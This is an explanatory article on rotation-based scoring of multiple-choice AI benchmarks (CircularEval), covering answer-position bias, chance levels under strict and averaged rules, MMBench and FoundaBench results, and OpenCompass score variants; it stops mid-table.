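# Scoring multiple-choice benchmarks by option rotation: CircularEval and answer-position bias

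## How rotation scoring works and what guessing earns under it

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question comes with a short list of candidate answers, usually four, labeled A to D, and an answer key records the correct letter. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, covers 57 subjects in this format. The evaluator scores a model by counting how many of its letters match the key. This takes little effort and leaves little room for argument about whether an answer was close enough. However, a model can choose the correct letter for reasons unrelated to the answer beside it.

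Rotation scoring addresses that weakness by asking each question several times, moving the candidate answers round by one place each time, and checking whether the model still picks the right one. In the strict form, which Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) named CircularEval in *MMBench*, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly every time.

### Letter preference and the answer key

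An option's content is the text of the candidate answer, and its letter labels its place in the list, so whatever content comes first gets A. A model has a letter or position preference if it tends to choose a certain letter or place regardless of the content there.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, called this selection bias and measured it in 20 language models. They drew 1,000 MMLU questions with exactly 250 right answers at each letter. The open model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. They also rearranged the whole test so that the right answer was always at the same letter. llama-30B scored 68.2% when every right answer was at A and 41.2% when every right answer was at D. Only the arrangement differed between the two runs, so it accounts for the 27-point gap.

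A model might favour the symbol A or the first position, which coincide in an ordinary list. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions from scientific papers that chose D on 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so a single ordering could not show whether the system favoured the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by scrambling the labels in some runs and removing them in others. They measured how often a model recognised the right answer at each of the four letters. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread in those rates was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 with none. They concluded that the symbols cause most of the effect, although in some other models a good part of it remained without labels. Rotation scoring does not separate the two, because it moves only the contents of the options and keeps the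 label A at the top of the list.

Newer models show much less position bias, with exceptions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU with the right answer fixed at each letter in turn and measured the gap in score between the best and worst letters. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the gap reached 56.9 points when the prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a direct answer. Depending on the prompt, the gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 and between 1.5 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason at length before answering had almost no gap. These results are for English questions; on Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points.

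A model that always picks the same letter scores the share of questions for which that letter is correct. On a four-option benchmark with a balanced answer key, that is 25%, the same as random guessing.

Yang, Akkoyun and colleagues (2026), in *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?*, tested two models that take laser scans of street scenes as input. On 2,000 four-option questions about when an event happened, both models chose A every time and scored 24.15%, the share of those questions whose correct answer was A. Yang and colleagues also give a bound for models that choose A less often. If a model answers A on a share s of the questions, its accuracy can differ from the always-A score by at most 1 − s, because only its other answers can make a difference. A model that answers A 96% of the time therefore scores within 4 percentage points of the always-A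 score, whatever its other answers are.

Always choosing the same position can score higher when the answer key is unbalanced. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes and objects, used a three-option task in which one position held the right answer 39% of the time. Several small models chose that position almost every time and scored about 39%, which would look like a modest success against the nominal chance level of 33%. For MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, *MMMU-Pro* (2024) lists 22.1% for random choice and 26.8% for choosing the most frequent letter. The imbalance is extreme in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), where the task is to pick the better of two items. The better item came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a program that always picks the first item gets the same score. The paper describes this as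 an accident of construction and supplies a tool that randomises the sides.

Some answer keys are unbalanced because language models now write many of the questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had 15 models generate multiple-choice questions and recorded where each put the right answer. Llama models often favoured A, Gemini models favoured B and C, and nearly all the models underused D. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, shuffled the options before using its questions because GPT-4o, which wrote them, had put the right answer second far too often.

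Shuffling the options once before release balances the answer key, so always answering A earns 25% again. But the score still includes questions the model got right by luck along with those it knew, and a single pass can't show which are which.

### Four rotations and three scores

A rotation is a cyclic shift of the options. Each option's content moves the same number of places, and content that moves past one end returns at the other. The question "Which planet has the shortest year?", with the options Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, has the four rotations below. Each row's name shows which original options now fill the four places.

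| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Right letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABCD | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | A |
| BCDA | Venus | Earth | Mars | Mercury | D |
| CDAB | Earth | Mars | Mercury | Venus | C |
| DABC | Mars | Mercury | Venus | Earth | B |

Each planet appears once at each letter. The method depends on this property, which holds for any number of options K, given K rotations. The direction of the shift does not matter. *CMMU* (2024), a Chinese benchmark that adopted the method, goes from ABCD to DABC first and produces the same four lists in a different order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) numbers the places from 0 to K − 1 and defines rotation s as moving the content at place j to place (j + s) mod K.

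Rotations are a small sample of the possible orders. Four options allow 24 orders, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Zheng and colleagues chose cyclic shifts because they multiply the computation by K, while the full set of orders would multiply it by K factorial. However, cyclic shifts usually keep neighbouring options together in the same order. Venus comes directly after Mercury in three of the four lists above, and never directly before it. If a model's choice depends on which options are adjacent, rotation will mostly fail to show it.

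Once the model has answered every rotation, the evaluator can compute three scores from the same answers. Let a_q(s) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly under rotation s and 0 if it does not, with s = 0 for the original order. For N questions with K options each:

```
single-order accuracy      = (1/N)  Σ_q a_q(0)
rotation-averaged accuracy = (1/NK) Σ_q Σ_s a_q(s)
all-rotations score        = (1/N)  Σ_q [ a_q(0) × a_q(1) × ... × a_q(K−1) ]
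```

Most benchmarks report single-order accuracy, which MMBench calls VanillaEval. Rotation-averaged accuracy counts each rotation as a separate question. The all-rotations score gives a question 1 if the model answers every rotation correctly and 0 otherwise. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the rotation average soft-circular and the all-rotations score hard-circular. A model that picks Mercury in three of the four lists, including the original, gets 1 for this question in single-order accuracy, 0.75 in rotation-averaged accuracy and 0 in the all-rotations score.

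Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. If every rotation counts as a separate question, a six-option question counts three times as much as a two-option one. The average over rotations can then differ from single-order accuracy even if option order does not affect the model.

### The chance level

Suppose a model has no idea what any of the options mean and picks letters at random, choosing A with probability p1, B with probability p2, and so on up to pK. It makes a fresh, independent choice each time. Over the K rotations the right content stands at every letter exactly once, so to pass them all the model has to choose A when the right content is at A, B when it is at B, and so on through the list. The probability of that is

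```
p1 × p2 × ... × pK  ≤  (1/K)^K
```

The inequality holds because the probabilities add up to 1, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. A letter guesser therefore does best by choosing each letter equally often, which scores 25% with two options, 3.7% with three, 0.4% with four and 0.03% with five.

Any unevenness in how a guesser picks letters lowers its pass rate. If it chose letters in the proportions that Zheng and colleagues recorded for llama-30B, it would pass 0.33% of four-option questions. With 70% on A and 10% on each of the others, it would pass 0.07%. A model that always gives the same letter scores zero, because that letter holds the right answer in only one rotation. *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about how actions change a scene, uses the strict rule so that a preference for a letter earns no credit.

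Under averaging, a letter guesser's expected score is 1/K for K options, or 25% for four, whichever letters it prefers. It is right with probability p1 when the correct content is at A, p2 when it is at B, and so on, and these probabilities sum to 1 over the K rotations. Averaging therefore removes any advantage from an unbalanced key but keeps the ordinary reward for guessing, while the strict rule removes nearly all of both. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) uses the average on the grounds that the strict rule lowers scores unfairly, especially for questions with many options, where a lucky pass is almost impossible.

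With two options the strict rule is much weaker, since a model that guesses evenly between them still passes one question in four. In the street-scene benchmark, Yang and colleagues used a similar rule. They paired yes-or-no questions that had identical wording but different scenes and opposite answers, and gave credit only when a model got both right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on the individual questions and 0% on the pairs. A model that ignores the scene and says yes with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is the product formula for K = 2 and is at most 25%. One of the two models answered 53.3% of the individual questions correctly and 12.4% of the pairs.

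Asking the same question repeatedly in one order would also defeat random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has about a one in ten million chance of answering correctly all ten times. But with the order fixed, a model that always answers A would still be right all ten times whenever the correct option is A.

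The chance level of 0.4% assumes that the model guesses by letter and guesses afresh each time. The strict rule removes the reward for that kind of guessing, but a model can also guess by content. If it always picks the longest option, it picks the same one under every rotation and passes the question whenever that option is right. With four options, that would be 25% of the time if length carried no information, and more if it did. Yang and colleagues built a guessing rule of this sort for their questions about when an event happened. It used only the length of time each option covered, not the scan or the description of the event, and it scored 69.3%. Rotating the options would not change its answers, except where two options tied.

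### What a fall in the score can mean

Most models fall between blind guessing and full knowledge. Suppose a model picks the right content in any order on 60% of the questions and picks A on the rest. On a balanced four-option key, it gets 60% from the questions it can answer and a quarter of the remaining 40% from luck, so its single-order accuracy is 70%. Its rotation-averaged accuracy is also 70%. Its all-rotations score is 60%, which is the share of questions it can answer, because picking A fails three of the four rotations on every other question.

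The ten-point fall would be nearly the same if the model guessed uniformly instead of always answering A, so it doesn't measure the letter preference. With uniform guessing, the expected single-order accuracy is still 70%, and the all-rotations score is 60% plus 0.4% of the remaining 40%, or 60.2%.

A model can rule out half the options and still get no credit under rotation scoring. In the planets example, suppose a model has ruled out Earth and Mars, cannot decide between Mercury and Venus, and picks whichever is listed first. It is right under ABCD, CDAB and DABC, but under BCDA, Venus is at A and Mercury is at D, so it picks Venus. A model that always picks the earlier of two candidates will fail this way on any question, whatever the rival option, because one rotation puts the right answer last. A model that always picks the later one fails in the rotation that puts the right answer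 first.

The table gives expected scores, in percent, for models that answer 60% of the questions correctly in any option order and differ in how they answer the rest. It assumes that each question has four options, that the right answer appears equally often in each position, and that it is equally likely to come before or after the most plausible wrong option.

| On the 40% it does not know, the model | Single-order | Rotation-averaged | All rotations |
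| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always says A | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| guesses evenly among four options | 70 | 70 | 60.2 |
| narrows to two and takes the earlier | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| narrows to two and guesses afresh each time | 80 | 80 | 62.5 |

The model with the largest fall, 20 points, has more knowledge than the model that always answers A. It scores ten points higher on single-order accuracy, but the two score the same under the strict rule. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to measure how many answers a model can reliably identify, zero seems fair on a question where the model has only narrowed the options to Mercury and Venus. If the aim is to rank models that are all uncertain about many questions, the strict rule discards a real difference between them.

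These models differ in how their unstable answers are distributed across the letters. Across all rotations, the model that always guesses A gives that letter in 55% of its answers and each other letter in 15%, while the model that guesses evenly gives each letter in 25%. Ok and colleagues separately measure the flip rate (how often the chosen content changes with the option order) and the positional skew (how unevenly the changing answers are distributed across the letters).

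There is also a simple reason not to make much of the bare fact that a score fell. The original order is normally one of the rotations. A question that passes all the rotations has therefore passed in the original order too, and the all-rotations score cannot be higher than single-order accuracy. It cannot be higher than the accuracy in the worst of the K orders, either. Moving from one score to the other, a model either drops or stays where it is, and any model that is unsure of some answers will probably drop, with or without a letter preference. (This is strictly true only if both scores use the same set of answers. If the evaluator runs the original order again and the model's output varies between runs, a small rise is possible.)

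The size of the fall is informative, especially when compared with the average. Each failed question contains between one and K wrong answers, so if the rotation-averaged accuracy is A, the all-rotations score must be at most A and at least 1 − K(1 − A), or zero if that is negative. On a four-option test with an average of 90%, every 100 questions produce 400 answers, 40 of them wrong. The all-rotations score is 90% if those 40 all belong to the same ten questions, and 60% if they fall on 40 different questions. A score of 88% would therefore mean that the model gets a small group of questions wrong in nearly every order, so changing the order makes little difference. A score of 62% would mean that the model answers most of the failed questions correctly in three orders and incorrectly in one.

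## MMBench: the benchmark that introduced CircularEval

Liu and colleagues began work on MMBench in May 2023. At the time, researchers had two main ways to test a vision-language model, which takes images and text. They could compare its answers with reference answers, but then "bicycle" counted as wrong if the reference was "bike". Or they could ask people to judge the answers, but this took a lot of labour, and another group might have judged them differently. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, but a model can get some right by guessing.

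The 2024 revision of MMBench has 3,217 questions, up from 2,974 in the first version. Each question has an image and two to four options, and tests one of 20 abilities, such as reading text in a picture, comparing the colours of two objects or predicting what will happen next. Every ability has at least 125 questions. Student volunteers collected the questions, more than 80% of them from the internet. The whole set also has a Chinese translation. Liu and colleagues published the answers to the development set, about 40% of the questions, and keep the answers to the rest, the test set, on a server that scores submissions.

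### The apple example and the cost of four passes

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for asking each question more than once. First, guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, which leaves less room for real differences between models to show. Second, the models they looked at favoured some letters. Across all rotations, the right answer was at B 26.4% of the time, but one early model chose B 42.1% of the time. Another chose A or B for three quarters of its answers, though those letters were right just over half the time.

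Their worked example is a picture of four apples, with the question of how many there are. The model sees the options in four orders:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Model's letter | Right letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B | C |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

In the third pass the model chose B, which was "one apple" in that order, so it scores zero on the question. A model that picked uniformly at random would get at least three of the four passes right only about 5% of the time, so this model was probably not just guessing.

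The evaluator could have stopped after the third pass, because the question had already failed. Stopping early is why CircularEval takes less than N times the compute of a single run, where N is the number of options. InternLM-XComposer2, the strongest model in the 2024 comparison, passed every rotation on 79.1% of the development questions and failed the original order on 16.2%. If all the questions had four options, it would need about 3.5 passes per question. OpenFlamingo v2, the weakest, would need between 1.4 and 2.1. Stopping early therefore saves less compute as models improve. It also leaves out answers needed to compute the rotation average or count how often the model picks each letter.

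### Chance on a mix of option counts

Random guessing passes all the rotations of a four-option question 0.4% of the time, but MMBench also has questions with two and three options, where guessing succeeds more often. The share of each type can be calculated from how often each letter is the right answer. Every question has its right answer at A in exactly one rotation, but only questions with three or four options have it at C, and only those with four have it at D. Over all the rotated copies, Liu and colleagues found the right answer at A in 26.4%, at C in 25.1% and at D in 22.1%. Dividing 22.1 by 26.4 gives the share of questions with four options, about 84%. The figure for C then gives 11% with three options and 5% with two.

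| Options | Share of questions | Chance in one order | Chance under all rotations | Points added to the all-rotations chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 84% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 11% | 33% | 3.7% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 25% | 1.23 |
| All | 100% | 27% | 2.0% | 1.98 |

The two-option questions are a twentieth of the benchmark and supply more than half of its chance level under the strict rule.

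As a check, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the test questions without the images. It scored 2.9%, which they describe as random-level. That is a little above 2%, and the excess is uneven. GPT-4 scored 0.6% on the broadest perception questions, such as those about the style or mood of an image, and 7.4% on questions about relations between people, animals or objects. This difference could come from a larger share of two-option questions in the second group or from clues in the wording.

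The low score is partly due to how the benchmark was made. Before settling the question set, Liu and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Qwen-Max without the images, under the all-rotations rule. If enough of the three models answered a question correctly, a person checked it and removed it if the image was unnecessary. Liu and colleagues give the threshold as more than half of the models in one place and more than two in another. GPT-4 therefore helped to choose the questions on which it later did badly, so the 2.9% doesn't show how often ordinary image questions can be answered without the image.

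The filter is also lenient, because it catches only the questions that a language model can answer from the text in every option order. If the wording rules out two of the four options and the model has to guess between the others, the question will usually get through and raise single-order scores for reasons unrelated to the image. Newer language models might also be able to answer more questions from the text alone. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the questions from other image benchmarks without the images, and the models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. They did not use the all-rotations rule or include MMBench, so these figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 2.9%, but they are a reason to repeat that check with current models.

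### Twenty-one models under both rules

Liu and colleagues tested 21 models on the MMBench development set, both with CircularEval and by asking each question once. For each model, they list the CircularEval score and how far it falls below the single-order score, so adding the two numbers gives the single-order score. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the figures describe only that generation.

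Some of every fall is just the loss of lucky guesses, and it helps to know how much. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions in any order and guesses evenly on the rest. With the chance levels above, and assuming the development set has the same mix of option counts as the whole benchmark:

```
single-order accuracy = k + 0.272 (1 − k)
all-rotations score   = k + 0.020 (1 − k)
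fall                  = 0.252 (1 − k)  ≈  0.35 × (1 − single-order accuracy)
```

The accuracy of a model of this kind falls by about a third of its error rate. The last column of the table gives this predicted loss for eleven of the models, next to their actual loss. Ranks among all 21 models are in brackets.

| Model | Single-order, % | All rotations, % | Fall, points | Fall expected from even guessing |
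| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4v | 85.1 (1=) | 74.3 (3) | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 (1=) | 76.4 (2) | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 (3) | 79.1 (1) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini-Pro-V | 82.6 (4) | 70.9 (5) | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-InternLM2-20B | 79.8 (5) | 72.8 (4) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79.5 (6) | 62.9 (11) | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 78.0 (7) | 62.4 (13) | 15.6 | 7.6 |
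| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8 (10) | 67.2 (7) | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7 (13) | 62.5 (12) | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1 (16) | 36.1 (19) | 27.0 | 12.8 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 (21) | 2.6 (21) | 34.1 | 21.9 |

Liu and colleagues say on the project's code page that a drop of 10 to 20 points is common. In the 2024 comparison, seven models lost less than 10 points, seven lost between 10 and 20, and seven lost more than 20. The median loss was 11.7 points.

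The scores of the two larger LLaVA models fall almost exactly as far as even guessing predicts, so for them CircularEval mostly removes credit for lucky guesses. The scores of CogVLM and Qwen-VL-Plus fall more than twice as far as predicted. Answering A whenever the model doesn't know would not explain this, because it lowers the score by about as much as even guessing. These models must have answered many questions correctly in some option orders, more often than a guesser would, and incorrectly in others. They may have switched between two options, or favored a letter strongly enough to choose it over the answer the image supported, or the scoring may have missed some of their answers. The two published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. InternLM-XComposer2's score falls slightly less than predicted, which would happen if it often chose the same wrong answer regardless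 of position.

The strict rule changes the order of the models, though mostly within groups. The same seven models are at the bottom with or without it. At the top, InternLM-XComposer2 moves from third, 1.3 points behind GPT-4v and Qwen-VL-Max, to first by 2.7 points. CogVLM leads LLaVA-v1.5-13B by 2.2 points when each question is asked once but trails it by 4.8 under all rotations. The development set has only about 1,290 questions, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a two-point lead could easily be noise. However, InternLM-XComposer2 is also first under the strict rule on the separate test set, again by 2.7 points, and LLaVA-v1.5-13B is 3.3 points ahead of CogVLM there.

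Liu and colleagues present wider gaps between models as a benefit of CircularEval, citing the two LLaVA-v1.5 models. The 13B model leads the 7B model by 2.1 points in one order and by 4.7 under all rotations. Part of the increase comes from removing the credit for guessing, which stretches the whole scale by about a third and would turn 2.1 points into 2.8. The rest arises because the 7B model's score drops more than guessing predicts, while the 13B model's does not. This is a real difference in how stable their answers are, but it is measured imprecisely, since the gap on the test set is 3.5 points.

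OpenFlamingo v2 is the extreme case. Its single-order accuracy of 36.7% is low but clearly above the 27% expected from guessing. When it must answer correctly under all rotations, it scores 2.6%, close to the 2% expected from guessing evenly among the options. On the test set it scores 2.3%, less than GPT-4 scored without seeing the images. More than 99% of its answers contained a letter that simple rules could read, so formatting doesn't explain the low scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to its lack of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

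The extra ten points in the original order are harder to explain. The model's preference for certain letters may have happened to match the original answer key. The published letter counts don't settle this, because they cover the rotated copies, which are balanced by design. Or the model may have known some answers too weakly to pick them again when the order changed. Either way, of the questions it got right in the original order, it got almost none right in all the other rotations.

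### Refusals and misread answers

A model can also fail a rotation by declining to answer. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4v did so in 1.8% of all passes, Gemini-Pro-V in 1.6% and Qwen-VL-Max in 0.1%. About three quarters of the questions that GPT-4v refused involved recognising a celebrity. When they rescored the test set as if each model had answered every refused question correctly, GPT-4v's score rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, Gemini-Pro-V's from 70.2% to 72.6% and Qwen-VL-Max's from 75.4% to 75.5%.

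These are upper limits, since the models would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. They are small, but large enough to put GPT-4v above Qwen-VL-Max. Requiring a correct answer in every pass can also magnify the effect of refusals. Gemini-Pro-V refused 1.6% of passes but lost up to 2.4% of questions, which is consistent with refusals scattered over different questions, since one refusal in four passes is enough to fail a question. GPT-4v lost about the same share of questions as the share of passes it refused, which is what would happen if it refused the same celebrity questions in every order.

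Misread answers are a bigger problem for some models. Many early models replied in a sentence rather than with a letter, so Liu and colleagues scored each reply in two steps. They first used simple rules to find a letter. If that failed, they gave GPT-4 the question, options and reply, and it chose the option that matched best, or returned Z if none did. The rules alone extracted an answer from 91.8% of GPT-4v's replies, 77.4% of Qwen-VL-Plus's and 64.8% of VisualGLM's.

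Liu and colleagues also computed the all-rotations scores on the development set with the second step left out:

| Model | Rules only, % | Rules, then GPT-4, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VisualGLM-6B | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 43.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4v | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 72.9 | 76.4 |

Qwen-VL-Plus scores 13 points below Qwen-VL-Chat when the evaluator extracts answers with rules alone, but 3.4 points above it when GPT-4 reads the difficult replies. The extraction method can therefore change a model's score as much as the choice between testing one option order and testing every rotation.

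GPT-4 also makes mistakes when reading replies. Volunteers read about 420 of the replies that the rules could not parse, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 91.5%. At that rate, disagreements would affect 0.7% of all replies from GPT-4v, 8% of which needed a reader, and 3% of all replies from VisualGLM. Any one of these could make the model fail a question it had otherwise passed. Using a language model to read these replies mattered much more than which one was used. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with other language models, VisualGLM's score changed by up to 1.4 points and the scores of the leading commercial models by at most 0.3.

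### MMBench in 2025 and 2026

By September 2024, the MMBench server had processed more than 20,000 submissions, and Liu and colleagues counted about 200 models on the leaderboard. Researchers still use the benchmark widely. It is one of the eight benchmarks in the default average on the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of vision-language models, according to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

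Leading models now score between the low 80s and the low 90s. The table combines scores from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and from the model cards that Qwen, a model developer at Alibaba, published for its Qwen3.5 models in 2026. All are for the English questions of version 1.1.

| Model | MMBench, % | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 92.8 | Qwen3.5 model card |
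| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6 | Qwen3.5 model card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | Qwen3-VL report |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 89.5 | Qwen3-VL report |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8 | Qwen3-VL report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3 | Qwen3.5 model card |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | Qwen3.5 model card |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 86.6 | Qwen3-VL report |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 85.3 | Qwen3-VL report |
| GPT-5, high effort | 83.8 | Qwen3-VL report |
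| Qwen3-VL-2B, thinking | 79.9 | Qwen3-VL report |

MMBench still separates small models from mid-sized ones. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the score rises from 79.9% at 2 billion parameters to 89.5% at 32 billion, but the 235-billion model scores slightly lower. The two best Qwen3.5 models differ by 0.2 points, which would be two or three questions on a development set the size of the 2024 one. *CoT4Det* (2025) compares six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which all score between 80.8% and 84.6%.

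The order of the top models is also hard to reconcile with their other results. GPT-5 mini scores 2.8 points higher than the full GPT-5 on MMBench but 5.2 points lower on MMMU. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 gets 83.0% on the English questions and 74.3% on their Chinese translations. With extended thinking, it gets 79.4% and 84.9%. In 2024, no model scoring above 70% differed by more than about 2 points between the two languages. It seems unlikely that the model perceives images so much better in one language and that extended thinking changes which language that is. Refusals or misread answers seem more plausible causes, though the published scores don't show which. The Qwen team appears to have run these GPT-5 and Claude tests itself, but it took the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure from an earlier technical report.

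The top models often score close together on image benchmarks of this age. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 other benchmarks, and the models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. Such questions do little to distinguish current models.

Papers vary in how much they disclose about MMBench scoring. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) states that a model must answer every reordered version correctly, and uses scores from the official test server. *MiCo* (2026) labels its MMBench figures "Circular accuracy". *CoT4Det* reports only "accuracy" under standard protocols, and the evaluation section of the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives scores without stating the rule. Many authors use VLMEvalKit, the toolkit behind Liu and colleagues' own leaderboard, so an unlabelled score may well follow the strict rule. The number of questions can also be unclear. *Hierarchical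 Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) lists MMBench at 4,329 items, which looks like a count of rotated copies because it is 3.7 times the 1,164 questions in the first version's development set.

The missing label matters more now that the top models' scores are so close. If 92.8% were a single-order accuracy, a model that guessed at random on the questions it didn't know would score about 90.3% under all rotations. That 2.5-point difference is as large as the gap between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

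## OpenCompass and the benchmarks that adopted or altered the rule

Every MMBench question comes with an image, but the all-rotations rule works just as well on text. OpenCompass' *CircularEval*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for evaluating language models, explains how to apply the rule, using as its example C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four options each. The evaluator adds a short piece of code that specifies which fields hold the options and the correct answer's letter. The toolkit produces the reordered copies and updates the correct letter in each. The example also adds "-circular-4" to the test's name, which keeps the results separate from ordinary C-Eval scores.

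### acc, perf and more_num

OpenCompass computes three kinds of score:

- `acc` counts every reordered copy as a separate question.
- `perf` gives credit for a question only if the model answers every copy correctly.
- `more_num` gives credit if the model answers at least `num` copies correctly, so `more_3` allows one mistake in four.

The suffix shows which option orders the score covers: `origin` for the original order, `circular` for the four rotations and `all_possible` for all 24 permutations. Single-order accuracy is `acc_origin`, rotation-averaged accuracy is `acc_circular`, and the all-rotations score is `perf_circular`.

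The table shows an example with four questions, on which a model answers 4, 3, 2 and 0 rotations correctly. In this example, the model gets the first two questions right and the other two wrong when the options are in their original order.

| Question | Rotations right | acc_origin | acc_circular | more_1 | more_2 | more_3 | perf_circular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
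| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 50% | 56.25% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

With four options, `more_4` is the same as `perf_circular`. The average of the four threshold scores, (75 + 75 + 50 + 25) / 4, is 56.25%, which equals `acc_circular`. The two are always equal when every question has four options, because a question answered correctly in r of its four orders passes exactly r thresholds. Models with the same average can have different threshold scores. For example, a model that answered some questions correctly in every order and the rest incorrectly in every order could score 56.25% at all four thresholds.

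The chance level depends heavily on the threshold. A model that guesses uniformly at random passes `more_1` on 68.4% of questions, `more_2` on 26.2%, `more_3` on 5.1% and `more_4` on 0.4%. A model that always answers A is right in one rotation of every question, so it scores 100% on `more_1` and zero on the rest. `more_3` looks like a reasonable compromise, since one refused or misread reply doesn't fail a question and guessing still scores low, but none of the four benchmarks described below uses it.

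### Four rotations or 24 permutations

Using all 24 orders takes six times as many prompts as using the four rotations, so a 1,000-question exam needs 24,000 prompts instead of 4,000. The strict score can only stay the same or fall, because the four rotations are among the 24 orders. In the example above, only question 1 could still pass, and only if the model also got it right in the other 20 orders.

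The longer test also penalizes occasional slips much more. A model that knows an answer but has an independent 1% chance of slipping on each order passes four rotations 96% of the time and 24 permutations only 79% of the time. Guessing evenly among the options already passes only 0.4% of the time with four rotations, so adding more orders can reduce that rate very little.

The 24 permutations do have an advantage for partial credit. Suppose a model has narrowed the four options to two and always picks the earlier one. If the wrong option comes directly after the right one (counting A as following D), the model is right in three of the four rotations. It is right in two if the options are two places apart, and in one if the wrong option comes directly before the right one. The model knows the same amount in each case, but it gets credit under `more_3` only in the first. Over all 24 permutations,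 it is right in exactly 12, wherever the two options started.

### FoundaBench

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FoundaBench*, applied the rule to 3,354 four-option questions in Chinese, citing OpenCompass for the method. The benchmark has 985 common-sense questions and 2,369 on school subjects. They scored 12 models in the original order and seven of them under all four rotations as well. The models date from about 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The appendix gives these all-rotations scores:

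| Model | Common sense, % | Reasoning questions within common sense, % | School subjects, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM-70B | 67.1 | 49.5 | 45.4 |
| InternLM-123B | 65.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 52.8 | 25.3 | 40.3 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 47.7 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.7 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 26.8 | 8.0 | 11.9 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's 20.4% on reasoning is above the chance level, which is 0.4% here rather than 25%. If the model guessed evenly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score about 40% in a single order.

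Li and colleagues also set a pass mark of 60% for school subjects, the usual exam standard, and one of 68% for common sense, the average score of their human testers. None of the seven models reaches either mark under all rotations. This comparison is harsh because a 60% pass mark is meant for an exam that asks each question once.

All seven models lost points under the strict rule, and ChatGLM lost the most. The appendix doesn't list the original-order scores, but Li and colleagues give two of them in the text, for InternLM-123B on common-sense questions, which they divide into reasoning and memory. If the memory questions are the six categories other than reasoning, we can calculate the all-rotations score for memory from the appendix. The last column gives the fall that even guessing would produce.

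| InternLM-123B | Original order, % | All rotations, % | Fall, points | Fall expected from even guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
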